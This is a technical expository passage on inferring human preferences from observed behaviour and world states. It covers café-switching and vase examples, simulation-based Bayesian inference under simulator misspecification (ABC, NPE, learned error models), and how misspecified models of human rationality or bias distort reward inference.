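These results suggest that an observer should learn more about what people want while their behaviour is still changing. A made-up example shows how this could work for people who choose instead of drifting. A new café opens in a town where everyone goes to the old one. Each day, every customer decides whether to switch. The new café is worth $w$ more than the old one, and switching in either direction costs effort $c$. If customers are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$ and treat each day as a separate choice, their switching probabilities are

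$$P(\text{old}\to\text{new})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c-w}},\qquad P(\text{new}\to\text{old})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c+w}}$$

These probabilities are 30% and 10% in one town, and 60% and 20% in another. Both towns settle with 75% of customers at the new café, because the share depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. But the preferences differ. Customers in the first town value the new café about 0.7 units more than the old one and lose 1.5 units by switching, while those in the second value it 0.9 units more and lose only 0.5.

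An observer who arrives a year later can't tell these towns apart by counting customers. But on the first day, 30% of customers are at the new café in one town and 60% in the other, and on the second day the shares are 48% and 72%. The counts from these two days are enough to work out each town's two switching probabilities, and from those $w$ and $c$, without tracking individual customers.

Snapshots of a population do not reveal $\beta$, because more randomness in people's choices can offset larger rewards. Cells are different because they move faster on a steeper landscape, and the Boltzmann formula has no equivalent of that speed. The theorem about cells therefore cannot be used to measure the absolute strength of human preferences. In a settled town, snapshots show preferences only relative to noise and mixed with the cost of switching. If the town is changing, they can separate the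 preference from the cost, but still show both only relative to noise.

The intact vase was also observed before the world had settled into its long-run state, since a Boltzmann-rational Alice with unlimited chances would eventually break any vase of finite value to her.

### Learners and experts

In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in people who are still learning what they like. They consider someone who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, while an observer sees each choice but not the reward. Once the person has settled on the best option, their choices show only which one it is. While they are still learning, how soon they give up on an option also shows how much worse it is than the best.

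Guo and colleagues prove a limit on this inference. With rewards between zero and one and an option that the learner tries $n$ times on average, there are cases in which no method can get the expected error in that option's estimated reward below

$$\frac{1}{16\sqrt{n}}$$

An efficient learner rarely tries bad options, so $n$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles $n$ and lowers the limit by only 30%. Exploration that does not respond to the rewards doesn't help either. A gambler who tries machines at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best one reveals nothing about how much worse the others are.

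Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner believes about the options, since these beliefs drive the choices and may be wrong. They use only the rounds when the learner is still exploring, because afterwards very different beliefs lead to nearly the same behaviour. In both papers, the observer sees an ordered record of one learner's choices, which contains more information than snapshots of a population.

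### One world instead of thousands

The cell results rely on large numbers of nearly independent copies. At time 0.5, finding a single cell at zero would favour the slow process over the fast one by a factor of only 1.17. With 200 independent cells, the evidence would typically favour the true process by a factor of 80 or more. Alice, however, has only one house, and 200 photographs of it taken in an afternoon would all show practically the same state.

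Repeated observations of one individual have an advantage over snapshots because the observer knows that the earlier and later states come from the same individual. The table compares what different observations would show about the slow and fast processes.

| Observation | Slow process | Fast process |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a settled population, at any time | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of a population 0.5 time units after starting at zero | 0.63 | 0.86 |
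| Correlation between two states of one settled individual, 0.5 time units apart | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The last row shows that following individuals, as ecologists do when they track animals, can distinguish the processes even at equilibrium. *The Langevin diffusion as a continuous-time model of animal movement* (Michelot, Étienne and Gloaguen, 2018) models an animal that drifts towards habitat it prefers, with a weight for each measured feature of the landscape, much like the linear reward in RLSP. Here the potential represents a preference. Two simulated animals whose speed parameters differ by a factor of 100 end up using the landscape in the same proportions, so a map of where they spend their time reveals the feature weights but not the speed, while the track of a single animal can reveal both.

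In the version of the model used in *Inferring resource selection and utilization distributions* (2026), an animal's velocity at equilibrium is independent of its location, so a snapshot that also recorded how fast each animal was moving would add no information about habitat preferences.

A crowd may also contain fewer independent observations than people. If a thousand people move around a festival in groups of ten that always stay together, a photograph contains only about a hundred independent choices. Cells are not fully independent either. *Differentiation is accompanied by a progressive loss in transcriptional memory* reports that sister cells have more similar gene activity than unrelated cells of the same type. Biologists can recover some of the history that plain snapshots lack by marking cells so that they can later reconstruct which descended from which. *Comprehensive Lineage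 Tracing Maps the Landscape of Cell Fate Decisions* did this for over 1.4 million cells from 16 mouse embryos and resolved about 75% of the cell divisions.

Combining observations of different people also requires them to want the same things. Suppose a town's customers are always split evenly between two cafés. They might all be indifferent and choose at random each day, or half might be devoted to one café and half to the other. Daily counts are the same in both cases, and an observer who treated the customers as copies of one person would infer indifference. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2022) makes a related distinction for large populations whose members respond to one another. Population-level data give a reward for society as a whole, which does not determine the individual reward, so the paper infers the individual reward from individuals'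 trajectories. In the café example, an observer could distinguish the two cases by recognising a few customers on a second visit, since devoted customers would return to the same café and about half of the indifferent ones would switch.

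## When the simulated world is wrong

The inferences so far mostly relied on simulators that describe the world correctly. Shah's example of a dusty vase shows what can happen when a simulator doesn't. Suppose that dust settles on a clean vase with probability 0.1 each day and stays until someone wipes it off. If nobody cleans the vase for 30 days, it is dusty with probability

$$1-0.9^{30}\approx 0.96$$

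If Alice never cleans the vase, it will almost always be dusty, whether she likes dust or has never thought about it. If she wiped it once a week, it would be dusty on about a third of all days. A dusty vase is therefore about three times as likely if she never cleans it as if she cleans it weekly. At most, the dust shows that she did not bother to clean.

Now suppose the observer's simulator leaves out the fact that dust settles on its own. The vase was clean a month ago, so in this simulator it can be dusty only if Alice put dust on it. Suppose this takes six units of effort, and she has one chance to do it each day. With $\beta=1$ and each day treated as a separate choice, she does it at least once in 30 days with probability 0.07 if she is indifferent to dust, and almost certainly if a dusty vase is worth six units to her. An observer who starts with even odds between these two possibilities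 ends up 93% sure that she wants the vase dusty. If the simulator included settling dust, the same observer would be only 51% sure.

The faulty simulator also causes the opposite mistake. After 30 days, a clean vase is good evidence that someone has been cleaning it, because only 4% of neglected vases are still clean. The simulator leaves out settling dust, so an untouched vase stays clean in it, and the observer would miss the evidence that Alice cares.

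If the simulator had no action for adding dust, no history would end with a dusty vase, and the observed state would have zero probability under every reward. The observer would then know something was wrong. The error is harder to notice when Alice could have produced the state herself, because the observer can then attribute to her preferences what the simulated physics leaves out.

### More houses, the same mistake

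As with the unmodelled wind in the thrown-ball example, more data would make the observer more confident without correcting the error. Suppose they visit thousands of houses whose owners are indifferent to dust and never clean, and find that 96% of the vases are dusty after 30 days. The faulty simulator produces the same share if every owner sprinkles dust with probability 0.1 per day. For that, a dusty vase has to be worth

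$$w=6+\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx 3.8$$

As the number of houses grows, the posterior narrows around 3.8, although the true value is zero. Visiting the houses after ten days or a hundred would not reveal the error either, because a clean vase becomes dusty with probability 0.1 each day in both the simulator and the world, so the two match at every horizon.

Statisticians call the value 3.8 a pseudo-true value, meaning the parameter value that brings a wrong model as close as possible to the data. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, review how different methods behave in this situation. Under some technical conditions, an exact posterior concentrates on

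$$\theta_\star=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\star\,\|\,P_\theta\big)$$

where $P_\star$ is the true distribution of the data and $P_\theta$ is the model's distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the section on summaries. The same value makes the data as probable as possible on average. "Closest" therefore describes the fit to the data, and the closest-fitting reward can be far from what the person wants. In the dust example the divergence is zero at 3.8, and the answer is still wrong.

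### A bell curve with the wrong variance

Often no parameter value can match the data, and then the result depends on the algorithm as well as the model. *Model Misspecification in ABC* (Frazier, Robert and Rousseau, 2017) demonstrates this with a bell curve whose centre $\theta$ is unknown. An analyst assumes that 100 measurements have a variance of 1, when the true variance $\sigma^2$ is 2 or 3, and summarises them by their mean and variance.

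With many measurements, the model's two summaries settle at $\theta$ and 1, and the observed ones settle at the true centre, which is 1, and $\sigma^2$. The smallest possible distance between them is

$$\min_\theta\sqrt{(\theta-1)^2+(1-\sigma^2)^2}=|\sigma^2-1|$$

The closest fit here is $\theta=1$, which is also the true centre. The methods differ in how reliably they find it and how much uncertainty they report.

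An exact posterior peaks at the sample mean, and its 95% interval extends 0.196 to either side. The width doesn't depend on how scattered the measurements are, because the model assumes a variance of 1. If the true variance is 3, the sample mean varies with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the interval contains the true centre only 74% of the time.

ABC keeps the parameter values whose simulations lie close to the data, but it can never get closer than the gap $|\sigma^2-1|$. With a smaller tolerance it would reject nearly everything. Analysts often keep a fixed share of the simulations, such as the closest 1%, so they always get an answer, however poorly it fits. Frazier and colleagues proved that if the tolerance shrinks towards the gap at a suitable rate, the accepted values concentrate on the one that fits closest. That value depends on how the analyst measures distance, so two analysts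 with the same data and the same wrong model can get different answers. If the tolerance falls below the gap, ABC can also favour values whose simulations vary a lot, because some of those simulations land near the data by chance.

Many analysts follow ABC with a regression adjustment, which corrects each accepted value for the remaining difference between its simulation and the data:

$$\tilde\theta^{\,i}=\theta^i-\hat\beta^{\top}\big[\eta(z^i)-\eta(y)\big]$$

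Here $\eta(z^i)$ and $\eta(y)$ are the simulated and observed summaries, and $\hat\beta$ is the slope from a regression of the accepted parameter values on their summaries. When the model is right, the differences between the summaries are small and the adjustment makes the posterior more accurate. In the bell-curve example, the centre and the variance are unrelated, but a regression on a limited sample will usually give a nonzero slope by chance. If the true variance is 3, the difference is 2, so a slope of 0.1 moves every accepted value by 0.2, which is enough to push the true centre out of a typical interval.

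Frazier and colleagues measured how often 95% intervals contained the true centre, using 1,000 data sets for each variance and 25,000 simulations per analysis. The table adds figures for the exact posterior, calculated from the formula for its interval.

| Method | True variance 1 (model correct) | True variance 2 | True variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 95% | 83% | 74% |
| Plain ABC | 98% | 96% | 91% |
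| ABC with linear adjustment | 94% | 72% | 46% |
| ABC with neural-network adjustment | 95% | 73% | 42% |
| ABC with modified linear adjustment | 94% | 80% | 71% |

Plain ABC does best under the wrong model because its intervals are wider. When the true variance is 3, they average 0.62 wide, compared with 0.38 for the linear adjustment. An analyst who knew the true variance would use an interval 0.68 wide. The modified adjustment in the last row compares each simulation with summaries simulated at plain ABC's estimate, which removes the gap that the model cannot close. This brings the coverage close to that of the exact posterior. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from assuming the wrong variance, which this kind of adjustment cannot correct.

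### Asking a network about data it has never seen

NPE, which trains a neural network to turn data into a posterior, faces a different problem. If the simulator's variance is 1, the sample variance of 100 simulated measurements averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.14. An observed variance of 2 is about seven standard deviations away, so the network has to extrapolate from simulations unlike the data. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*. NPE concentrated most of the probability far from the correct posterior, even though the sample mean was typical of the simulations and was the only statistic needed to find that posterior.

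An exact posterior for the wrong model would have stayed near the sample mean, so NPE adds its own error to the model's. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) found the same pattern when it compared NPE with a standard sampling method that evaluates the likelihood. The two posteriors were almost identical when the simulator was correct but differed considerably when it was wrong. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* notes that researchers have proved that exact posteriors and simple ABC settle on a closest fit, but have not yet proved this for neural methods.

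NPE can still do well when the model is wrong. Kelly and colleagues fitted a time-series model in which each value is a new random shock plus $\theta$ times the previous shock, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1. The data came from a different process, in which neighbouring values are uncorrelated but the size of the fluctuations changes over time. The sensible answer is $\theta=0$, which makes neighbouring values uncorrelated in the model too. ABC converged on this value, and NPE also did well. Neural likelihood estimation, which trains a network to predict data from parameters instead of the reverse, ended up at the edge of the permitted range. Synthetic likelihood, which treats the summaries as normally distributed, produced several peaks away from zero because it measures a mismatch relative to how much the simulated summaries vary. Kelly and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict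 how the neural methods will behave in such cases.

### Two kinds of overconfidence

Hermans and colleagues used correct simulators, so the overconfidence they found (see the first section) came from errors in computation. When the simulator is wrong, even a perfectly computed posterior can be overconfident, as the exact posterior in the table shows. More simulations won't fix this, and they may not help NPE extrapolate either, because hardly any of them will resemble the data.

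Researchers began to measure the second problem in neural methods later than the first. Kelly and colleagues report that Cannon, Ward and Schmon imitated "Volmageddon", a 2018 episode in which financial products tied to market volatility lost most of their value, in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (2022). Common SBI methods gave poor inferences in this test.

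Ward and colleagues tested NPE on four problems with small, realistic errors, using 50,000 simulations and 1,000 test observations per problem. Two were the bell curve and a ten-dimensional version with extra noise. In an epidemic model, 5% of weekend infections went unrecorded until Monday. In a model of tumour growth, cells had died in the tumour's core. NPE was overconfident on these problems and occasionally gave the true parameters almost no probability. These extreme failures distorted the averages, so the paper reports full distributions instead. The tests are small by current standards, but recent papers still use the epidemic and tumour problems as benchmarks.

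### Checking the simulator

A predictive check uses real data, unlike the coverage test that Hermans and colleagues used. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior, simulates new data with them, and compares it with the observed data. Ward and colleagues point out that a mismatch may come from the simulator or from the inference, and the check doesn't show which.

Frazier and colleagues propose two checks for whether the model used in ABC is wrong. The first is to lower the tolerance gradually and plot the share of simulations that ABC accepts. In a correct model with one parameter, this share falls roughly in proportion to the tolerance. In a wrong model, it drops to almost nothing while the tolerance is still well above zero. In the bell-curve example, the difference became visible once the true variance exceeded about 1.33. The second check compares the estimates from plain and regression-adjusted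 ABC, which diverge when the model is wrong. With a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms, this check detected the wrong model in 96% of data sets when the true variance was 2 and in 99% when it was 3.

Other checks ask whether the data look like anything the simulator produces. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* trains a network on simulated data to estimate the evidence $p(x)$, the probability of data $x$ averaged over the prior. It then computes

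$$\text{p-value}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\big\{\hat p(x_i)<\hat p(x_o)\big\}$$

where $x_o$ is the observed data and $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are simulated data sets. A p-value of 0.01 means that only 1% of the simulated data sets are less probable than the observed one. It does not mean that the model has a 1% chance of being right.

A modeller also needs to know what is wrong. The method of Ward and colleagues assigns each summary a probability, initially 50%, that the simulator gets it wrong. In the epidemic example, this probability rose for the correlation between one day's infections and the next, and fell for most of the other summaries. That could lead an epidemiologist to check the weekend reports. The method was less useful when noise had disturbed all ten summaries, because none stood out. If a model can match either of two summaries but not both, it may also be impossible to tell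 which one it gets wrong.

None of these checks would reveal that the simulator leaves out settling dust. If indifference and a wish for dust are equally likely a priori, the simulator produces a dusty vase 54% of the time and a clean one 46%. The p-value for a dusty vase is therefore 0.46, which doesn't indicate a problem. A posterior predictive check also passes, because 94% of new simulations from the posterior end with a dusty vase.

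The observer could detect the error by assuming in advance that nobody wants dusty vases. Under that assumption, one dusty vase has a probability of 0.07, and three that Alice would have had to sprinkle with dust separately have a probability of 0.0004. The observer should then suspect that the simulated physics is wrong. But if Alice has an unusual preference that the observer has ruled out, the observer would blame the physics for something she did on purpose.

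### Inference with a simulator known to be imperfect

Better checks don't always lead to a better simulator, so researchers have also developed methods that give usable answers with a wrong one. Several of them add an error model, which describes how real data might differ from simulated data. If $y$ is the observed data and $x$ is what the simulator would have produced without the error, then

$$p(\theta\mid y)=\int p(\theta\mid x)\,p(x\mid y)\,dx$$

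The method of Ward and colleagues assumes that each summary is equally likely to be almost exactly right or to have an error that could be large. It generates values of $x$ that are plausible for the simulator and compatible with the observation, passes each one to an ordinary NPE network, and combines the resulting posteriors. In the bell-curve example, it keeps the observed mean and replaces the impossible variance with one that the simulator can produce, which gives a posterior close to the correct one. On all four test problems, the method was less overconfident than NPE and tended to give the true parameters more probability. Its posterior in the epidemic example was also much narrower than NPE's, so the method was not just adding uncertainty. *Robustifying Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2025) applies a similar idea to ABC, with extra parameters that absorb the mismatch. The resulting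 method is less sensitive to a wrong model than plain or regression-adjusted ABC.

An error model can itself be wrong, so O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, learn theirs from 10,000 real observations whose parameters are unknown. They compare this method with ordinary NPE and with NPE whose simulations include a fixed error model. The scores below are the average difference between actual and intended coverage. Zero is ideal, negative scores mean overconfidence, and about −0.5 is the worst possible.

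| Problem | Ordinary NPE | Fixed error model | Learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour with dead cells | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic with weekend delays | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum with extra measurement noise | −0.45 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Spectra of unusual stars | −0.29 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

The fixed error model worked well on the first two problems but did worse than ordinary NPE on the star spectra. There the physics was right, but the stars differed from those that were likely under the prior. The learned error model was never overconfident, though its uncertainty estimates for the pendulum were too wide. Good coverage did not guarantee accuracy, since ordinary NPE's pendulum estimates were slightly closer to the truth than the learned model's. The learned model was stable with more than 100 observations, but its coverage was poor with very few.

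*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts the summary given to it. The method looks for the summary whose typical data set is closest to the observed measurements, using a distance measure that a few outliers barely affect. Suppose 95 of 100 measurements are near 1 and five faulty ones are near 21. The mean of all 100 is about 2, but most of them look like data with a mean of 1, so the method would give the network a value close to 1. It outperformed earlier robust methods in tests on simulated and real data. However, it is designed for data sets in which some of the points are bad, and it needs enough good points to identify the bad ones.

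*Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) combines ABC's ability to find a closest fit with NPE's efficiency. A rough ABC run first selects simulations that resemble the data, a step called preconditioning. The network trains on these, and an error model handles the remaining mismatch. Preconditioning matters because broad priors can generate many useless simulations. In one detailed model of a brain cell, 99.98% of simulations drawn from the prior had at least one undefined feature. The combined method improved accuracy and calibration on two artificial problems and one real one. Still, preconditioning only helps the network learn about the region where the wrong simulator comes closest to the data.

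The most direct remedy is calibration data, meaning real observations for which the analyst knows the true parameters. A method called RoPE uses them to learn how real and simulated data correspond. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *MA-SBI*, object that such data are usually missing, because people use SBI when they can't measure the parameters. They instead use text describing the circumstances of an observation, such as the instructions for a psychology experiment, to predict how the data will differ from the simulator's output.

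In a model of how people make quick decisions, the text-based method closed the whole gap between ordinary NPE and an ideal correction, and RoPE closed 80% of it. RoPE did much better on the epidemic with weekend delays, because the calibration data were enough to work out the delay. In its basic form, the text-based method needs real observations matched with simulator runs that used the same inputs. The benchmarks provide these matches automatically, but a real application may not.

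Real observations without known parameters are easier to collect. Some methods use them to make simulated and real data look alike, but Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, warn that a good overall match can lose the information needed to infer the parameters. For example, suppose half of all simulated houses and half of all real ones are tidy. A translation that swapped tidy and untidy houses would match these shares but reverse every conclusion about the owners. Jang and colleagues translate simulated data into realistic data and back, and penalise the translation if the original parameters become harder to infer. This improved results for a pendulum and for two physical devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, with larger gains where the simulator was further from reality.

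### One house and an unknown reward

Most of these methods need more information than a single observed state can provide. With one dusty vase, there is no majority of good measurements to reveal the bad ones, nor are there hundreds of other observations from which to learn an error model. As O'Callaghan and colleagues point out, a single observation contains only weak information about a simulator's errors, and a method that relies on it depends mostly on the observation looking unlike the simulations. Preconditioning would keep the histories that end with a dusty vase, and in the faulty simulator Alice sprinkles dust in every one of them.

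An error model would help somewhat. Suppose the observer gives even odds to settling dust (with probability 0.1 a day) and, independently, even odds to a wish for a dusty vase worth six units. The vase is dusty with these probabilities:

| | Alice is indifferent | Alice wants dust |
|---|---|---|
| No dust settles | 0.07 | 1 |
| Dust settles | 0.96 | 1 |

After seeing the dusty vase, the observer is 66% sure that Alice wants dust, down from 93% without the error model but still well above the 51% that the correct simulator would give. Observing more houses would not resolve the uncertainty if every owner had the same preference, because dust that settles naturally and dust that owners sprinkle affect the vases in the same way. The observer would learn how quickly vases become dusty, but not how much of the dust the owners sprinkled.

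More flexible rewards make an error in the physics harder to detect. The reward for exactly the observed state, from the section on different rewards, can explain almost any state that Alice could have brought about, so a predictive check would find an almost perfect match whether the physics is right or wrong. A reward with fewer features can compensate for fewer errors. If dust is not among the features, the observer can't conclude that Alice likes it. Leaving out a feature is similar to using the robust summaries that Kelly, Warne and colleagues recommend, which discard aspects of the data that the model gets wrong. But the observer would also lose the evidence from a spotless vase, and would have to suspect that the physics of dust is wrong to know that dust should be left out.

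Calibration data would consist of houses whose owners' preferences the observer already knows. One way to learn those preferences is to ask. If Alice says she doesn't care about dust, and the observer believes her, her dusty vase becomes evidence about the physics. In the table, a dusty vase is then 13 times as probable if dust settles as if it doesn't, so the observer becomes 93% sure that dust settles. The observer can then use the improved simulator to interpret a clean bookshelf that Alice didn't mention. This works only for preferences that people can state, and only if the observer's questions happen to expose the simulator's faults.

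The observer can also test a reward-inference simulator without knowing anyone's preferences. The simulator consists of a model of the world and a model of the person, and the observer can check the first without the second. If a house stands empty for 30 days, the faulty simulator gives a dusty vase a probability of zero, since nobody was there to sprinkle dust. The actual probability is 0.96, so one visit will probably expose an error that observing thousands of occupied houses did not. Lindner and Shah used a similar separation when they trained the cheetah's inverse dynamics model on random movements, which have no goal to infer.

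An observer who watches an empty house learns only how it changes when nobody is in it. If Alice's footsteps stir up dust, her vases will get dusty sooner than those in the empty house, and an observer who ignores this could again mistake the difference for something she wanted. To measure the effect, the observer would need to watch someone walk around the house for reasons unrelated to dust.

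## When the person is modelled wrongly

An observer can check the physics of dust by visiting an empty house, but checking a model of Alice requires observing Alice. Her actions depend on both what she wants and how well she pursues it, and the observer sees only the combined effect of the two.

### One behaviour, any reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could separate a person's reward from the planner that turns it into behaviour. A planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly and ask which pairs of planner and reward satisfy $p(R)=\pi$.

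Suppose Alice always walks around the vase. She may want it intact and plan well, or she may want it broken and always choose the action that serves that goal worst. She may want nothing and walk that way regardless, or she may enjoy each of these steps and plan only one step ahead. All four explanations predict the same behaviour. Every reward is compatible with every policy because, for any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy. Watching Alice in other houses can reduce some of the ambiguities from the section on different rewards, but not this one, since the observer can extend each explanation to those houses too.

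The Boltzmann formula has the same problem. If we negate both $R$ and $\beta$, every $Q$ also changes sign, so the product $\beta Q$ and all the choice probabilities stay the same. Researchers assume that $\beta$ is positive, which means that Alice tends to choose what is better for her, but her behaviour alone could not confirm this.

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. With a little extra code to apply the planner to the reward, that program also produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The explanation that Alice wants nothing and just follows her policy comes close to this minimum. A sensible explanation probably has to contain more, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what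 she will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine.

This last step is an informal argument, which Armstrong and Mindermann state as a conjecture. Their result about opposite rewards is firmer. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner takes hardly any code in a reasonable programming language, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a reward from its negative. This is enough to make simplicity an inadequate guide, because the best actions under one are the worst under the other. Without further assumptions, whatever a robot does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

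### What the observer has to assume

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope a few would be enough for an observer to infer the rest from data.

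Researchers can write known biases into the planner by hand. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists models of people who avoid risk or give too much weight to the near future. Researchers can also try to learn the planner from data. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), Shah and others tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from similar tasks, but concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge. Some researchers hope to derive people's biases from limits on their time and memory, on the theory that a bias is often the best use of both. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

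Economists usually model people instead as choosing optimally, using information that the observer lacks (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). This can lead to the same choice probabilities as the Boltzmann formula. If Alice takes a route that looks worse, her choice is a slip under the Boltzmann model, but under the economic model she had a reason, such as wet paint on the other route. A robot that helps her should correct a slip but respect a reason, and it cannot tell which it was from the probabilities alone.

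A model can still predict well when it is unclear whether people act from preference or habit. Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps system that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. A recommended route can suit travellers in either case. The distinction matters more when a robot uses the inferred reward where the habit no longer applies.

### A short-sighted person on the ice

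A person's bias can help an observer infer their reward if the observer knows what kind of bias it is. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including over-optimism, loss aversion and short-sightedness. They gave the observer the correct model of each bias and computed exact posteriors over 64 candidate rewards in small random worlds. After 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except loss aversion was, at its most informative strength, more informative about the reward than perfect rationality.

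A short-sighted person's route can give more information about their preferences than a far-sighted person's. One example is a five-by-five gridworld of ice with holes and two rewards, where a step goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. Suppose the larger reward is worth 4 and lies beyond a hole, and the smaller one is closer. A far-sighted person makes the detour to the larger reward whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0, so an observer can't infer the smaller reward's value from the route. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so an observer can tell which value it has.

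The same short-sightedness misleads an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality. A person who plans at most four steps ahead takes the nearer of two rewards because the other is more than four steps away. The observer thinks the person compared both, and concludes that the nearer one can't be worth much less than the other.

A simplified version, invented for illustration, shows how large the error can be. The trip is a single choice with $\beta=1$, and each reward is worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with all 25 combinations equally likely at first. The true values are 4 for the far reward and 1 for the near one. The person sees only the near reward and takes it, as they would if it had any value above 0.

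| Observer | Probability given to the true rewards |
|---|---|
| Before seeing the choice | 4% |
| Knows that the person sees only the near reward | 5% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 0.4% |

The observer with the correct model rules out the five combinations in which the near reward is worthless, but learns nothing about the far reward. The observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality calculates that the choice is 20 times as probable if the two values are swapped as it is under the true values. This observer would have done better to ignore the choice, and each repetition would multiply the odds in favour of the swapped values by 20 again.

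*Human irrationality* reports similar harm in its random worlds and in a driving simulator, where assuming Boltzmann rationality could also be worse than keeping the prior. The simulator also shows that a known bias can help the observer, who had to identify one of four rewards, which takes two bits of information. A driver who planned three steps ahead revealed about one bit, and one who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost nothing, because all four rewards led to much the same driving.

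The observer can avoid most of the harm with an imperfect model. In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength inferred rewards much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than assuming none. However, the people were all simulated, and each had only one bias.

### When small errors stay small

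Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, and Hong and colleagues proved that even a slightly wrong model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They considered worlds with continuous actions and measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities. For any data and any assumed model, they could construct a person for whom this divergence is arbitrarily small in every state and the observed actions are the most likely ones. The squared error in the inferred reward is still more than half the maximum that the permitted range of rewards allows, so it has no upper limit when that range is unlimited.

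Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1 and prefers low numbers, except for a billionfold attraction to a tiny interval next to 1. If the interval is narrow enough, the person almost never picks from it, so the attraction hardly changes the choice probabilities. But an observer who sees such a pick and doesn't know about the attraction will infer a preference for high numbers. The example is adversarial because the attraction applies exactly where the observed data fall, and Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice.

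They also proved a positive result under two conditions. Exactly one reward must fit the data best. And for each action in each state, the logarithm of its probability, as a function of the reward weights, must curve downwards by at least some fixed amount $c$. Hong and colleagues call this strong log-concavity. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde\theta-\theta^{*}\big\|^{2}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\tilde\pi\big)$$

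Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred weights, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the true and assumed policies. The divergence is an average over the states the person visits. The squared error in the weights grows at most linearly with this divergence, so halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error and lowers the bound on the error itself by about 30%.

The curvature condition roughly means that if a higher weight makes an action less attractive, an even higher weight can't make it attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this rule. Going up is the best move if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The condition can also hold with a $c$ so small that the limit is useless. In the vase example with one chance, where the effort saved is worth 1, the curvature is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the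 probability that Alice breaks the vase. If her weight could be anything from 0 to 10, the smallest curvature is 0.00012. A divergence of only 0.01 then allows a squared error of about 160, while the square of the whole range is only 100.

The experiments were more encouraging than this calculation. In three gridworlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or gave too little weight to the future. In three versions of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, they misjudged the controls or were still learning to play. In every case, small divergences between the person and the model of them were accompanied by small errors in the inferred reward.

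Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten, then moved the observer's model in steps from near-perfect play towards this policy. As they did so, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. This is an easy test, because the reward was a single number and the model moved straight towards the behaviour it had to match. Someone improving a model of Alice has no such target and could fix one bias while making another worse.

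### How the two results fit together

The harm from short-sightedness is compatible with the bound on small errors because a short-sighted person is far from Boltzmann-rational. In the simplified ice example, the Boltzmann model assigns a probability of 5% to something the person always does, a divergence of about 3. Predicting 50% when the true probability is 60% gives a divergence of only 0.02. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the divergence from a wrong discount factor, proportional to the difference between the assumed and true factors. But with four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.9, the limit is 320, which is too large to guarantee anything. Better models of people should therefore help on average, but a model with the wrong kind of bias may be too far off for the bound to be useful.

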